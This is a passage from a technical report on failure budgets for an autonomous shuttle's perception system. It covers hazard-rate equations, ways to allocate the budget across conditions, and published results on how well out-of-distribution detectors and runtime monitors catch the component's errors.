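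Engineers are also likely to check the estimate every week and stop collecting data once it looks low enough, which makes them more likely to stop in a week when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it. On records of AI coding agents at work, this bound was tighter than Good-Turing bounds both with and without a correction for repeated checks.

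Li and colleagues count only new types of failure, which is more useful for safety than counting every new type of input. If the component failed on 3 of the 12 types seen once, and on no similar cases, the estimated rate of new types of failure is 0.003 per hour. Their basic method assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in service, but they extend it to cases where the two distributions differ. The shuttle needs that extension if its log covers only the summer.

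The 0.012 encounters an hour are already part of the 10, because a count of level 3 encounters estimates the exposure to all of level 3, including types absent from the log. The Good-Turing estimate shows how much of that exposure is to types with no test results. It can be made separately for each level. If one of the 12 types is at level 4, the exposure to unseen types there is 0.001 an hour. That is the entire level 4 exposure, so nearly every level 4 encounter will be of a new type.

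### The budget equation

An encounter can end dangerously in two ways. The component can fail without an alarm, or the detector can raise an alarm and the fallback can fail. Only one of these can happen in a given encounter, so their probabilities add up. Multiplying by exposure and summing over the levels gives the hazard rate:

H = Σ Eᵢ (pᵢmᵢ + aᵢqᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the exposure at level i, pᵢ is the probability that the component fails dangerously in an encounter, and mᵢ is the miss rate. The probability of an alarm is aᵢ, whether or not the component would have failed, and qᵢ is the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to work counts as no alarm.

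The miss rate applies only to encounters in which the component fails, so engineers can't calculate it from the overall alarm rate alone. Suppose the component fails in 100 of 10,000 level 2 encounters, and the detector raises an alarm in 9,900. If the 100 encounters without an alarm are unrelated to the failures, the component will fail in about one of them, and the miss rate is 1%. But the same unusual pose might cause both the component and the detector to fail. If the component fails in 50 of the encounters without an alarm, the miss rate is 50%, even though the detector raises an alarm in 99% of encounters.

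Putze and colleagues recommend a similar sum in their critique of ISO 21448. An example in the standard derives a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour from a tolerable rate of harm. It divides the rate of harm by the probabilities that the vehicle is in a situation where harm is possible, that nobody can prevent it, and that the injury is severe. Putze and colleagues object that the example covers only one chain of events, although most harms have several causes. They also want each probability to be conditional on all the earlier events in its chain. Their formula sums over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event.

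Salay and colleagues connect such a sum to tests of a perception component. They treat the tolerable probability of a crash as a "risk budget" and divide it among dangerous patterns of error. For each pattern, they multiply the error rate in each condition, such as rain, by how often the condition occurs, and add the results. The shuttle's equation has the same structure, with extra terms for the detector and fallback.

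### The shuttle's hazard rate

Suppose the failure budget is 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, or 100 per million hours. If one in 100 of these failures injures someone, the budget allows one injury per million hours. The figure is illustrative, and a real operator would have to justify it.

With this budget, the provisional limits from the boundary tests are much too loose for common conditions. At 9.4 encounters an hour, the Level 0 limit of failure on 0.05% of encounters would allow 4,700 failures per million hours, 47 times the whole budget. The example therefore assumes an improved component with the failure probabilities below.

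The detector misses 1% of failures at levels 2 to 4, where it raises an alarm on 99% of encounters. At levels 0 and 1, it raises an alarm on a random 0.1% of encounters. The fallback fails once in 10,000 uses.

| Level | Exposure per hour | Component failure probability | Failures per million hours, no detector | Failures per million hours, with detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.4 | 0.000001 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
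| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 900 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 900 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 5.1 |
| Total | 10 | | 2,360 | 93 |

Without a detector, the hazard rate is 2.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, about 24 times the budget. Levels 2 to 4 make up 1% of encounters but cause about 97% of the failures. With the detector, the rate falls to about 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, just within the budget.

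Level 2, with an exposure of 0.09 encounters per hour, shows how the equation works. Failures after a miss contribute 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per encounter, and fallback failures contribute 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099. Multiplying their sum by the exposure gives 17.9 failures per million hours. If the miss rate were 50% instead of 1%, level 2 alone would cause over 450 failures per million hours.

Raising more alarms at random on level 1 encounters would not lower the hazard rate, even though more than half of the remaining failures come from that level. Suppose the detector raised an alarm on a random half of these encounters. Half of the component's level 1 failures would then cause no harm, but the fallback would fail once in 10,000 uses, as often as the component does at that level. Alarms would increase from 0.11 to 0.36 an hour, or from one every nine hours to one every three.

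### When an alarm makes the shuttle safer

The level 1 result follows from a general rule. Suppose a detector can recognise the level of an input but can't tell which inputs within the level will make the component fail. If it raises an alarm on a share a of encounters, it catches the same share of failures, so the miss rate is 1 − a. The hazard per encounter is:

p(1 − a) + aq = p + a(q − p)

More alarms reduce the hazard only if p is greater than q, so the shuttle should reject inputs only at levels where the component fails more often than the fallback. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, the shuttle should reject inputs at levels 2 to 4 and accept those at level 0. Rejecting inputs at level 1 makes no difference to safety, so the shuttle should accept them to avoid unnecessary stops.

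Too much caution can therefore be dangerous. If the shuttle used its fallback in every encounter, it would have 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 dangerous failures an hour, ten times the budget. Even the few false alarms at level 0 add about one failure per million hours.

A detector that can pick out likely failures within a level may be useful even where the component is very reliable. Alarms then reduce the hazard if:

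p(1 − m) / a > q

The left side is the share of alarms in which the component would have failed. At level 0, with alarms on 0.1% of encounters, the detector would have to catch more than 10% of failures to do more good than harm. Alarms raised at random on 0.1% of encounters would catch only 0.1% of failures.

The rule treats a component failure and a fallback failure as equally harmful. If hitting a pedestrian is three times as bad as being hit from behind after a stop, the shuttle should reject inputs when 3p is greater than q. Rejecting level 1 inputs would then reduce total harm but raise the alarm rate to about 0.6 an hour.

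### When the assumptions are wrong

A fast vehicle with the same exposures and component might have no safe way to stop. After an alarm, it would have to swerve or hold its course without the component, and it would fail one time in five. With the same detector, its hazard rate would be about 21,900 dangerous failures per million hours, nine times the rate without a detector. The rate is higher because nearly every alarm now leads to a worse option, even though the detector works as well as before.

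Under the rule, this vehicle should reject inputs only at level 4, where the component fails half the time. That reduces the rate from 2,360 to about 2,060 per million hours, still 20 times the budget. To meet the budget without a detector, the component's average failure rate at levels 2 to 4 would have to fall from 2.3% to about 0.04%. Otherwise, the operator would have to avoid most of those conditions. This supports Lohn's objection to relying on detection alone.

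A fallback may also be less reliable in the conditions that trigger it. In fog, a driver behind the shuttle may not see it stop. If the shuttle's fallback failed once in 1,000 uses at levels 2 to 4, the hazard rate would rise from 93 to 182 per million hours. Rejecting those inputs would still be the right choice, but the shuttle would no longer meet its budget. Engineers need to test the fallback at each level because the same cause can affect both it and the component.

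Suppose the engineers underestimated the level 3 exposure by a factor of ten, and it is really 0.09 an hour. The contribution from level 3 rises from 9.9 to 99 per million hours, and the total rises to 182. To return to the budget by improving the detector alone, they would have to cut the level 3 miss rate almost twelvefold, from 1% to about 0.085%. The cut has to be more than tenfold because the fallback is also used ten times as often.

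The engineers could notice this mistake early in service, because they would expect about one level 3 encounter in the first 100 hours but would get about nine. Nine encounters on separate days would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but nine on one foggy morning would be much weaker evidence of a mistake.

Smaller errors in several exposure estimates also add up. Using the upper bound on exposure for every level gives 127 failures per million hours, so a log of 1,000 hours isn't enough to show that the shuttle meets its budget.

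Unseen types are harder to handle. If the engineers treat all 0.012 unseen encounters an hour as level 4, the hazard rate is about 149 per million hours. Even that rate holds only if the detector misses just 1% of failures on people unlike anyone in the tests. If it missed half of those failures, these encounters alone would cause 3,000 failures per million hours, 30 times the budget. This strengthens the case for a separate sensor that brakes for any solid object.

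### Ways to divide the budget

The simplest method is to give every level an equal share. Each of the five levels would get 20 of the 100 failures allowed per million hours. The shuttle would then exceed its share at level 1, which causes 50 failures, even though its total is within the budget. A fallback that is no better than the component can't help, so the engineers would have to improve the component's performance at dusk. Equal shares also depend on how the engineers define the levels. If they split level 1 into dusk and light rain, those conditions would get two shares instead of one.

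Dividing the budget by cost is more efficient. Engineers look for the cheapest way to remove each failure and stop when the total is low enough. Halving the miss rate at either level 2 or level 3 would prevent 4.5 failures per million hours, so they should choose whichever is cheaper. Halving it at level 4 would prevent only 2.5 and probably require more staged tests with unusual equipment.

This method can leave rare conditions poorly protected. The shuttle has about seven failures per million hours to spare, and using them at level 4 would save money. The miss rate there could rise from 1% to 2.3% without exceeding the budget. A hand-cyclist would then face a dangerous failure in more than 1% of encounters, but the average would hardly change because hand-cyclists are rare.

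This risk falls repeatedly on the same people. Fog affects everyone who uses the street, but a person who depends on a hand-cycle is a level 4 input on every trip. Suppose a fleet of 100 shuttles has 300 level 4 encounters a year, and one hand-cyclist accounts for 100 of them. Even at a miss rate of 1%, that person can expect a dangerous failure about every two years. Someone with 100 encounters a year on foot in daylight can expect one about every 9,000 years.

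A cap limits the hazard per encounter at every level, however rare that level is. With a cap of 1 in 1,000, the miss rate could be at most 0.18% at level 4 and 0.9% at level 3. The shuttle's overall hazard rate would fall only from 93 to 88 per million hours, but the hand-cyclist's expected interval between failures would increase from two years to ten. A stricter cap would lengthen that interval further, but detection alone can't bring the hazard per encounter below the fallback's failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

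ISO 21448 supports a cap. Putze and colleagues quote its requirement that no known scenario should lead to "an unreasonable risk for specific road users", in addition to its limit on total risk. To meet this requirement, engineers should apply the cap to recognisable groups as well as whole levels, because otherwise good results for people in costumes could hide bad results for hand-cyclists.

Setting a separate limit for each condition can also make a system more useful. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise an AI driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them, so the paper recommends a separate noise limit for each scenario. It also recommends limiting the share of severe errors, because two disturbances with the same average error can cause very different numbers of serious failures.

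Part of the budget should also go to hazards missing from the analysis. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating this reserve from NHTSA's list of typical crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could be a starting point for the reserve. They acknowledge that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers. This assumption is doubtful for the shuttle, since a human driver would rarely fail to recognise a hand-cyclist as a person.

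A sensible order is to set the cap first, then the reserve, and then divide the rest of the budget according to cost. The cap protects people in rare situations, and comparing costs avoids spending money on improvements that make little difference to anyone.

### When the detector slows the component

The detector affects safety through its alarms, but it can also slow the component down if both run on the same processor. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied this problem in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, using a simulated car that brakes when it detects a vehicle or pedestrian.

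The object detector and the OOD detector took turns using the graphics processor of a small embedded computer. Both had to finish within 250 milliseconds, which allowed four images a second. If either ran late, the system discarded its result. Larger images made objects easier to find but took longer to process, so a more accurate network could be less safe if it often missed the deadline.

The car braked if either network gave a positive result. Yuhas and Easwaran assigned a severity of 3 to failing to brake for a real obstacle, because it could cause a head-on collision, and a severity of 1 to braking for no reason, because it could cause a rear-end collision. They multiplied each severity by the probability of that error and added the results to get a risk score.

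The OOD images contained simulated rain. Images with no rain or 10% rain counted as in-distribution, because the object detector's performance began to decline above 10%. The researchers then searched for the lowest-risk combination of image sizes, detector type and alarm thresholds that used the processor no more than the original system did.

The best system without an OOD detector used 192 × 192 pixel images and had a risk score of 0.634. The best system with one reduced the images to 160 × 160 pixels, which left time for the detector to process 64 × 64 pixel images, and had a risk score of 0.210. The processor was busy about 92% of the time in both systems. The paper reports a 42.3% reduction in risk, which is the difference between the two scores, but the reduction relative to the first score was 67%.

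The OOD detector had to run first because the object detector would otherwise have occupied the processor for almost the whole period. Another type of OOD detector, which tries to reconstruct the image and measures the error, had a higher risk in every experiment because it often missed the deadline. At five images a second, no combination met the requirements. At three images a second, the networks had more time, but the lowest risk score was 0.274, so the longer deadline didn't improve safety.

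Most of the remaining risk came from unnecessary braking. The shuttle's budget has the same trade-off, since more alarms prevent component failures but trigger the fallback more often. The balance depends on exposure. The dataset had equal numbers of images at ten rain levels, eight of which counted as OOD, whereas most roads are dry much more often. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that their risk figures are valid only if the test data match operating conditions.

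They also assume that, when both networks finish on time, their errors are independent. Heavy rain could hide a pedestrian from the object detector and also affect the OOD detector, so the combined system may miss more obstacles than their calculation predicts. The shuttle's equation doesn't need this assumption because engineers measure the miss rate on the component's actual failures.

The shuttle's engineers should measure that miss rate on the final hardware, with both networks running. If the detector raises its alarm too late in 0.5% of the encounters where the component fails, those late alarms use half of the 1% miss rate allowed in the budget. Running the detector on a separate processor would remove the competition for computing time, but it would add cost and another part that could fail.

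## How well detectors recognise each level

The shuttle meets its failure budget only if its detector misses no more than 1% of the component's dangerous failures at levels 2 to 4. False alarms matter too, because each one triggers the fallback, which fails once in 10,000 uses. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, the shuttle stays within budget only if the detector raises an alarm on no more than about 0.8% of level 0 encounters. Either limit is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is much harder. For example, a detector that always raises an alarm misses no failures but exceeds the limit on false alarms.

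### How detectors score an input

Most detectors reduce each input to a single score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The simplest use the network's own confidence. A classifier's last layer gives each class a number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm when the largest softmax probability is low. Suppose the logits for "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "background" are 4, 1 and 0. The probability of "pedestrian" is then 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. A more unusual image might produce logits of 1, −2 and −3. The probability would still be 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An energy detector instead uses ln Σ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ are the logits, and this value falls from 4.07 to 1.07.

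Detectors that rely on a network's confidence can catch errors on familiar input, because confidence tends to be low when an input lies between known classes. They can't catch a hand-cycle that the network confidently classifies as a vehicle. They also can't catch a person whom a pedestrian detector misses completely, because the pedestrian detector assigns confidence only to the boxes it draws around people.

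Feature-distance detectors measure how far the network's internal features for a new input are from those seen in training, for example by the distance to the nearest training examples (KNN) or the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of each class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) explains that early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures, and later layers to whole objects. Engineers can therefore make the detector more sensitive to appearance or to content by choosing the layer. No layer helps if a hand-cycle differs from a vehicle only in features that the network never learned.

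A reconstruction detector uses a separate network, called an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x̂:

error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

This score can miss small objects because it averages the error over the whole image. If the usual error is 60 and a distant hand-cycle fills 1% of the image with an error of 600, the average rises only to 65.4. Dense fog may even lower the error, because a flat grey image is easy to rebuild.

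Checks on named conditions don't use the network. The shuttle compares its visibility reading with a fixed limit, such as 200 metres, and raises an alarm when the reading is too low. Dario and colleagues point out that such rules are simple enough for engineers to verify and certify. They work for fog, rain and darkness but can't detect a hand-cycle in sunshine.

### Why common metrics do not give the miss rate

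Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. It summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but the shuttle will use only one.

Suppose detector A scores 90% of fog images above every daylight image and the other 10% below every daylight image. Detector B scores all fog images above 90% of daylight images and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 90%. If false alarms are limited to 1% of daylight images, A misses 10% of the fog images and B misses all of them.

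Even a high AUROC can be inadequate. If the scores of familiar and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 95% misses half of the OOD images when it raises false alarms on 1% of familiar ones. To miss only 1%, it would have to raise false alarms on half of the familiar images. Keeping both error rates at 1% would require an AUROC of about 99.95%.

The other common metric, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), does use a particular threshold, but researchers disagree about what counts as a positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise false alarms when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. At that threshold, the detector misses 5% of OOD inputs, five times the share of failures that the shuttle's detector is allowed to miss.

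*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) counts familiar inputs as positives. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. An FPR95 of 20% then means that the detector lets through one OOD input in five. If OOD inputs were counted as positives instead, the same figure would mean that it flags one familiar input in five.

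Krumpl and colleagues also report FPR99, the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when it rejects 1% of familiar ones. They consider it more realistic because few industrial users could tolerate rejecting 5% of good items. It is also the published measure closest to the shuttle's requirement, since 1% is close to the shuttle's false-alarm limit of 0.8%.

However, these metrics all count unfamiliar inputs, whereas the miss rate counts component failures. A detector can catch nearly all unfamiliar inputs and still miss many component failures.

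They also apply to single images. If a false alarm on any one of the 40 frames in a hand-cyclist's crossing could stop the shuttle, and false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per frame would become 33% per encounter. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames are similar, but engineers would have to measure it.

### Results from near to far

The ICONIC-444 dataset provides an unusually clean test of how detection changes with distance. Krumpl and colleagues photographed over 3.1 million small objects, in 444 classes, as they fell through a prototype industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four tasks, from telling apart 7 kinds of almond product to recognising 324 kinds of food. Each object appears only once, and the researchers cleaned the machine between classes, so the OOD sets should contain few objects from the training classes.

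The researchers graded the OOD images into groups. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show things that aren't food, such as glass and stones. "Extreme" images come from unrelated public collections, and "synthetic" ones imitate problems such as camera failures and corrupted data. They tested 22 detectors that work without retraining the classifier.

GRAM, which examines how activations within the network's layers vary together, was the best detector. When it rejected 1% of familiar objects, it accepted 55% of near-OOD images, 37% of far-OOD images, 2% of synthetic images and almost no extreme images. The basic softmax detector accepted at least 75% in every group. ViM, which combines features and logits, had an AUROC of 94% on far-OOD images but accepted 57% of them.

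On the almond task, at a threshold that rejected 5% of almonds, GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, although a person could easily tell either from an almond. An average for far-OOD images would hide these failures, just as an average for level 4 could hide poor results for hand-cyclists.

GRAM's success also doesn't carry over to other images. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured GRAM's AUROC at 62% on near-OOD images and 80% on far-OOD images, compared with 76% and 85% for the softmax detector. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform industrial photographs produce more orderly internal features, which helps detectors that rely on them. Street scenes are much less uniform, so the shuttle's engineers can't choose a detector from the sorting-machine results alone.

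Zhang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark gives earlier figures for the gap between near and far out-of-distribution inputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues used the same protocol in March 2026 to test a new form of box abstraction. The table combines results from both studies for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. ResNet-50 is a conventional image network, and Swin-T is a transformer, a newer design.

| Detector | Network | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Gap in points |
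| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 85.2% | 9 |
| ASH | ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 95.7% | 18 |
| SCALE | ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 96.5% | 15 |
| New box detector | ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 95.1% | 17 |
| RMDS | Swin-T | 78.3% | 92.3% | 14 |
| New box detector | Swin-T | 83.0% | 93.0% | 10 |

ASH and SCALE reshape the network's internal activations before calculating a score, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector. SCALE, which builds on ASH, narrowed the gap between near- and far-OOD detection by about two points. The new box detector did not narrow it further on ResNet-50, but on the transformer it improved near-OOD detection by almost five points over RMDS, with little change in far-OOD detection.

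The softmax detector has the smallest gap between near-OOD and far-OOD scores in the table because it performs worst on far-OOD images, so a small gap doesn't by itself show that a detector is good. The size of the gap also depends partly on how the test sets were grouped. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by difficulty. On CIFAR-100, where they grouped the sets by content, the softmax detector did slightly better on near-OOD images (80%) than on far-OOD ones (78%).

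The detectors still raise many false alarms. On ResNet-50, the new box detector flagged 66% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of near-OOD images, and 22% when set to catch 95% of far-OOD images. SCALE did better, at 60% and 17%, but either detector would stop the shuttle many times a day.

### What graded scores add

The original box abstraction gives only a yes-or-no answer. For each class, it sorts the training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. Each cluster's ranges form a box. The monitor accepts a new input if its features fall inside any box for the predicted class.

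Yahiaoui and colleagues replace this decision with a score. One version counts the features that fall outside the box, and another adds up their distances from it. Suppose a box allows 0.2 to 0.6 for one feature, 0.1 to 0.4 for a second and 0.5 to 0.9 for a third. An input with values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 falls outside the first range by 0.1 and the third by 0.3, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.4. The detector keeps the lowest score among the boxes for that class.

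The strongest version also accounts for uncertainty about the class by weighting each class's count by its predicted probability. If the network assigns 60% to "pedestrian", with a count of 2, and 40% to "vehicle", with a count of 12, the combined score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6. This weighting made little difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but it raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 75.5% to 78.6%.

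The researchers tested only whether this score separates familiar images from OOD ones, so a count of 20 need not mean a higher failure rate than a count of 10. Before using bands of the score as shift levels, engineers would have to check it against failure counts, as they did for fog.

The tests also suggest that no single choice of features suits every level. On CIFAR-100, monitoring three earlier layers as well as the last one raised far-OOD AUROC from 83% to 90% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 80% to 77%. Early layers respond to textures and colours, which differ from the training data in far-OOD images but are much the same in near-OOD ones.

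*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), supports this with a different method. They used CLIP to measure each OOD set's distance from the training data, and grouped the sets into near, mid and far. They then ranked the detectors in each group and used statistical tests to find which ones tied for first.

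Detectors based on output probabilities were best at recognising errors on familiar images. On a conventional network, energy and similar scores were also among the best for near-OOD images. At mid and far distances, the best detectors used the geometry of the features, such as the distance to a decision boundary or to a typical member of a class. On a transformer, by contrast, a score based on gradients and a reconstruction error calculated from features both did consistently well.

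The study's raw scores aren't comparable across datasets, so it compares ranks, which don't show how large the gap between near and far is. For the shuttle, the main lesson is to consider different detectors for different levels, and to retest them if the engineers replace the network.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training on a separate set of OOD images can improve detection, within limits. On CIFAR-100, one of the methods they tested this way reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88%, compared with 81% for the best method without such images. But its training images closely resembled one of the near-OOD test sets, and it did no better on far-OOD images. Training on photographs of hand-cycles might therefore help the shuttle detect other low vehicles, but probably not people in costumes.

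### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

All of these benchmarks reward a detector for recognising unfamiliar images, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test. If f(x) is the model's answer for an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, they define the perfect monitor m* as follows:

m*(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 otherwise

A value of 1 means that the monitor rejects the input. The definition does not include the training distribution or distance from it. If the component recognises a person in light fog but misses one in sunshine, the perfect monitor therefore accepts the fog image and rejects the sunshine image, whereas a perfect OOD detector would do the opposite.

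The difference between the two tests matters less for completely new classes. If a classifier's only classes are cats and dogs, every image from a new class, such as frogs, will also be misclassified. But a hand-cyclist is still a person, and the shuttle's component may detect one correctly, so the two tests can give different results even for new content.

Guérin and colleagues tested whether OOD results are a good guide to error detection. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios, in which they tested six monitors.

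"Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" reports that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best OOD results may not be the best at catching errors. It also found that monitors improved when the training images that the network gets wrong were left out. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, which teaches it to accept the features of known mistakes.

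The experiments used the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms. A real system's threshold has to be chosen separately, and the shuttle's must give far more weight to missed errors at levels 2 to 4.

An earlier benchmark was even less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Sena Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets covering new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, gradual shifts and adversarial attacks, and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. They judged each alarm both on whether the image was OOD and on whether the alarm prevented a wrong answer, so an alarm on a familiar image that the classifier got wrong was a mistake by the first test but a success by the second. The results are five years old, but comparing monitors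 with random alarms is still a useful check.

There is still a good case for OOD detection as one layer of protection. Engineers need correct answers to calculate whether a monitor catches errors, and they have none for situations that nobody has recorded. An OOD detector can reject such inputs as a precaution. A detector that examines only the input can also raise an alarm before the component runs, without relying on the component's features. This independence helped in some tests on runway images.

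### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor by what they examine. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, an OOD monitor compares the input with the training data, and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's features or output for signs of error. By these definitions, most published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors, since they depend on the network's features or output.

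The researchers built an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and an OMS monitor for a network that finds runways in landing images. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll angle of no more than 10 degrees. The OOD monitor uses the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges in each image. The OMS monitor is an older, yes-or-no form of box abstraction, fitted only to runways that the network detected correctly.

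The OOD monitor follows a design by Torens and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Their flight-tested monitor for air-taxi landing combines checks on operating conditions with checks on image properties. The shuttle's engineers could combine its visibility sensor and camera in the same way.

Dario and colleagues kept only the 64% of images in the training collection that met the stated approach limits. They trained and tuned the network on images of 27 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew the box around it inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. The network made errors on 20.2% of the test images.

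| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

The percentages follow from the study's figures for errors caught and correct images rejected. A random monitor that rejected 20% of the images would catch about 20% of the errors, and about 20% of its alarms would be correct. The ODD and OOD monitors were barely better. The OMS monitor caught about as many errors with half as many alarms.

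Together, the three monitors missed 52% of the network's errors and rejected 39% of the images it got right. The researchers stress that the monitors complement each other, because together they caught nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate results. But if the three had caught errors independently, as random monitors would, they would have caught 51% between them, slightly more than they did. Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

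In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The ODD monitor couldn't detect the corruption because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The table shows the share of the network's errors that each of the other two monitors missed at mild, medium and strong corruption.

| Corruption | Missed by OOD monitor | Missed by OMS monitor |
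| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 15%, 1%, 0% | 77%, 72%, 66% |
| Defocus blur | 70%, 0%, 0% | 78%, 78%, 79% |
| Fog | 63%, 24%, 4% | 79%, 78%, 73% |
| Frosted blur | 81%, 85%, 30% | 82%, 84%, 80% |
| Noise | 0%, 0%, 0% | 88%, 94%, 94% |

The OMS monitor, which was the most efficient on ordinary images, missed at least two-thirds of the errors under every corruption. Dario and colleagues suggest that a perturbation that disturbs the network also disturbs a monitor that depends on it. The OMS monitor also has nothing to examine when the network draws no box, which may partly explain why it did worst under noise. The OOD monitor, which doesn't depend on the network, caught every error under noise.

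The OOD monitor rejected every noisy image. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of the images and missed 4% of the network's errors, while random rejection at the same rate would have missed 5%. The monitor therefore recognised the fog well but could barely tell which foggy images the network would get wrong. At the mild settings, where it accepted more images, it missed most of the errors under fog and both kinds of blur.

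Adding the OMS monitor helped most at these mild settings. In mild fog, the two monitors together missed 52% of the errors, compared with 63% for the OOD monitor alone. Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the OMS monitor to check the rest.

### Errors removed and coverage lost

A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. Coverage is the share of inputs the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. As engineers tighten the threshold, coverage falls, and risk should fall too.

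In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2023), Henriksson and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained three networks on one driving dataset, tested them on four, and rejected pixels whose features had a high Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class. This greatly reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels, even on datasets not used in training, but left more of the scene unlabelled.

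Suppose the shuttle used such a network, and it mislabelled 50,000 of the million pixels in an image. The monitor rejects 100,000 pixels, including 40,000 of the wrong ones. Coverage is then 90%, and the error rate among accepted pixels falls from 5% to 1.1%. A safety engineer can see from these figures how much the monitor reduces the error rate and how much of the image it rejects, which AUROC doesn't show.

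Even so, the monitor has missed 20% of the errors. The 10,000 it missed would be harmless if they were scattered along the edges of buildings, but if they were clustered they could cover an entire hand-cyclist. The shuttle's engineers would therefore need to draw the curve for encounters, counting each failure to stop as an error.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier use a related measure, AUGRC, based on the probability that the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer. That probability is p × m in the shuttle's budget equation, where p is the component's failure probability and m is the miss rate. AUGRC averages it over all thresholds, but the budget requires its value at one threshold and one level.

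### What a miss rate of 1% requires

For fog, rain and darkness, a miss rate of 1% looks achievable, because the shuttle can use its fallback whenever the visibility sensor, rain gauge or light meter indicates level 2 or above, without predicting which images its component will get wrong. The miss rate then depends on how often those instruments wrongly indicate a level below 2 in encounters where the component fails. Stopping each time is acceptable because encounters at levels 2 to 4 together occur only once every ten hours.

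This approach wouldn't work at level 1, where the runway results suggest that detectors are weakest, but the budget doesn't rely on the detector there.

It is much harder to detect that a person or vehicle is unfamiliar. No instrument measures how unusual a person looks, so the shuttle depends on a learned detector, and no published result comes close to the required rate. In one of the better results, GRAM accepted 37% of far-OOD objects on the sorting machine when it rejected 1% of familiar ones. If the shuttle's detector missed 37% of failures at levels 2 to 4 and raised false alarms on 1% of other encounters, the shuttle would have about 920 dangerous failures per million hours, nine times the budget.

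Lowering the threshold would only replace one source of failure with another, because alarms on half of all level 0 encounters would lead to 470 fallback failures per million hours.

The engineers therefore need another layer for new content, such as the separate sensor that brakes for any solid object. If the learned detector misses 37% of the component's failures, the sensor has to catch about 97% of those to bring the combined miss rate down to 1%. These failures may be harder to catch than average. For example, a hand-cycle close to the ground could be hard to detect for both the camera and a sensor mounted too high.

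## How much testing a coverage claim needs

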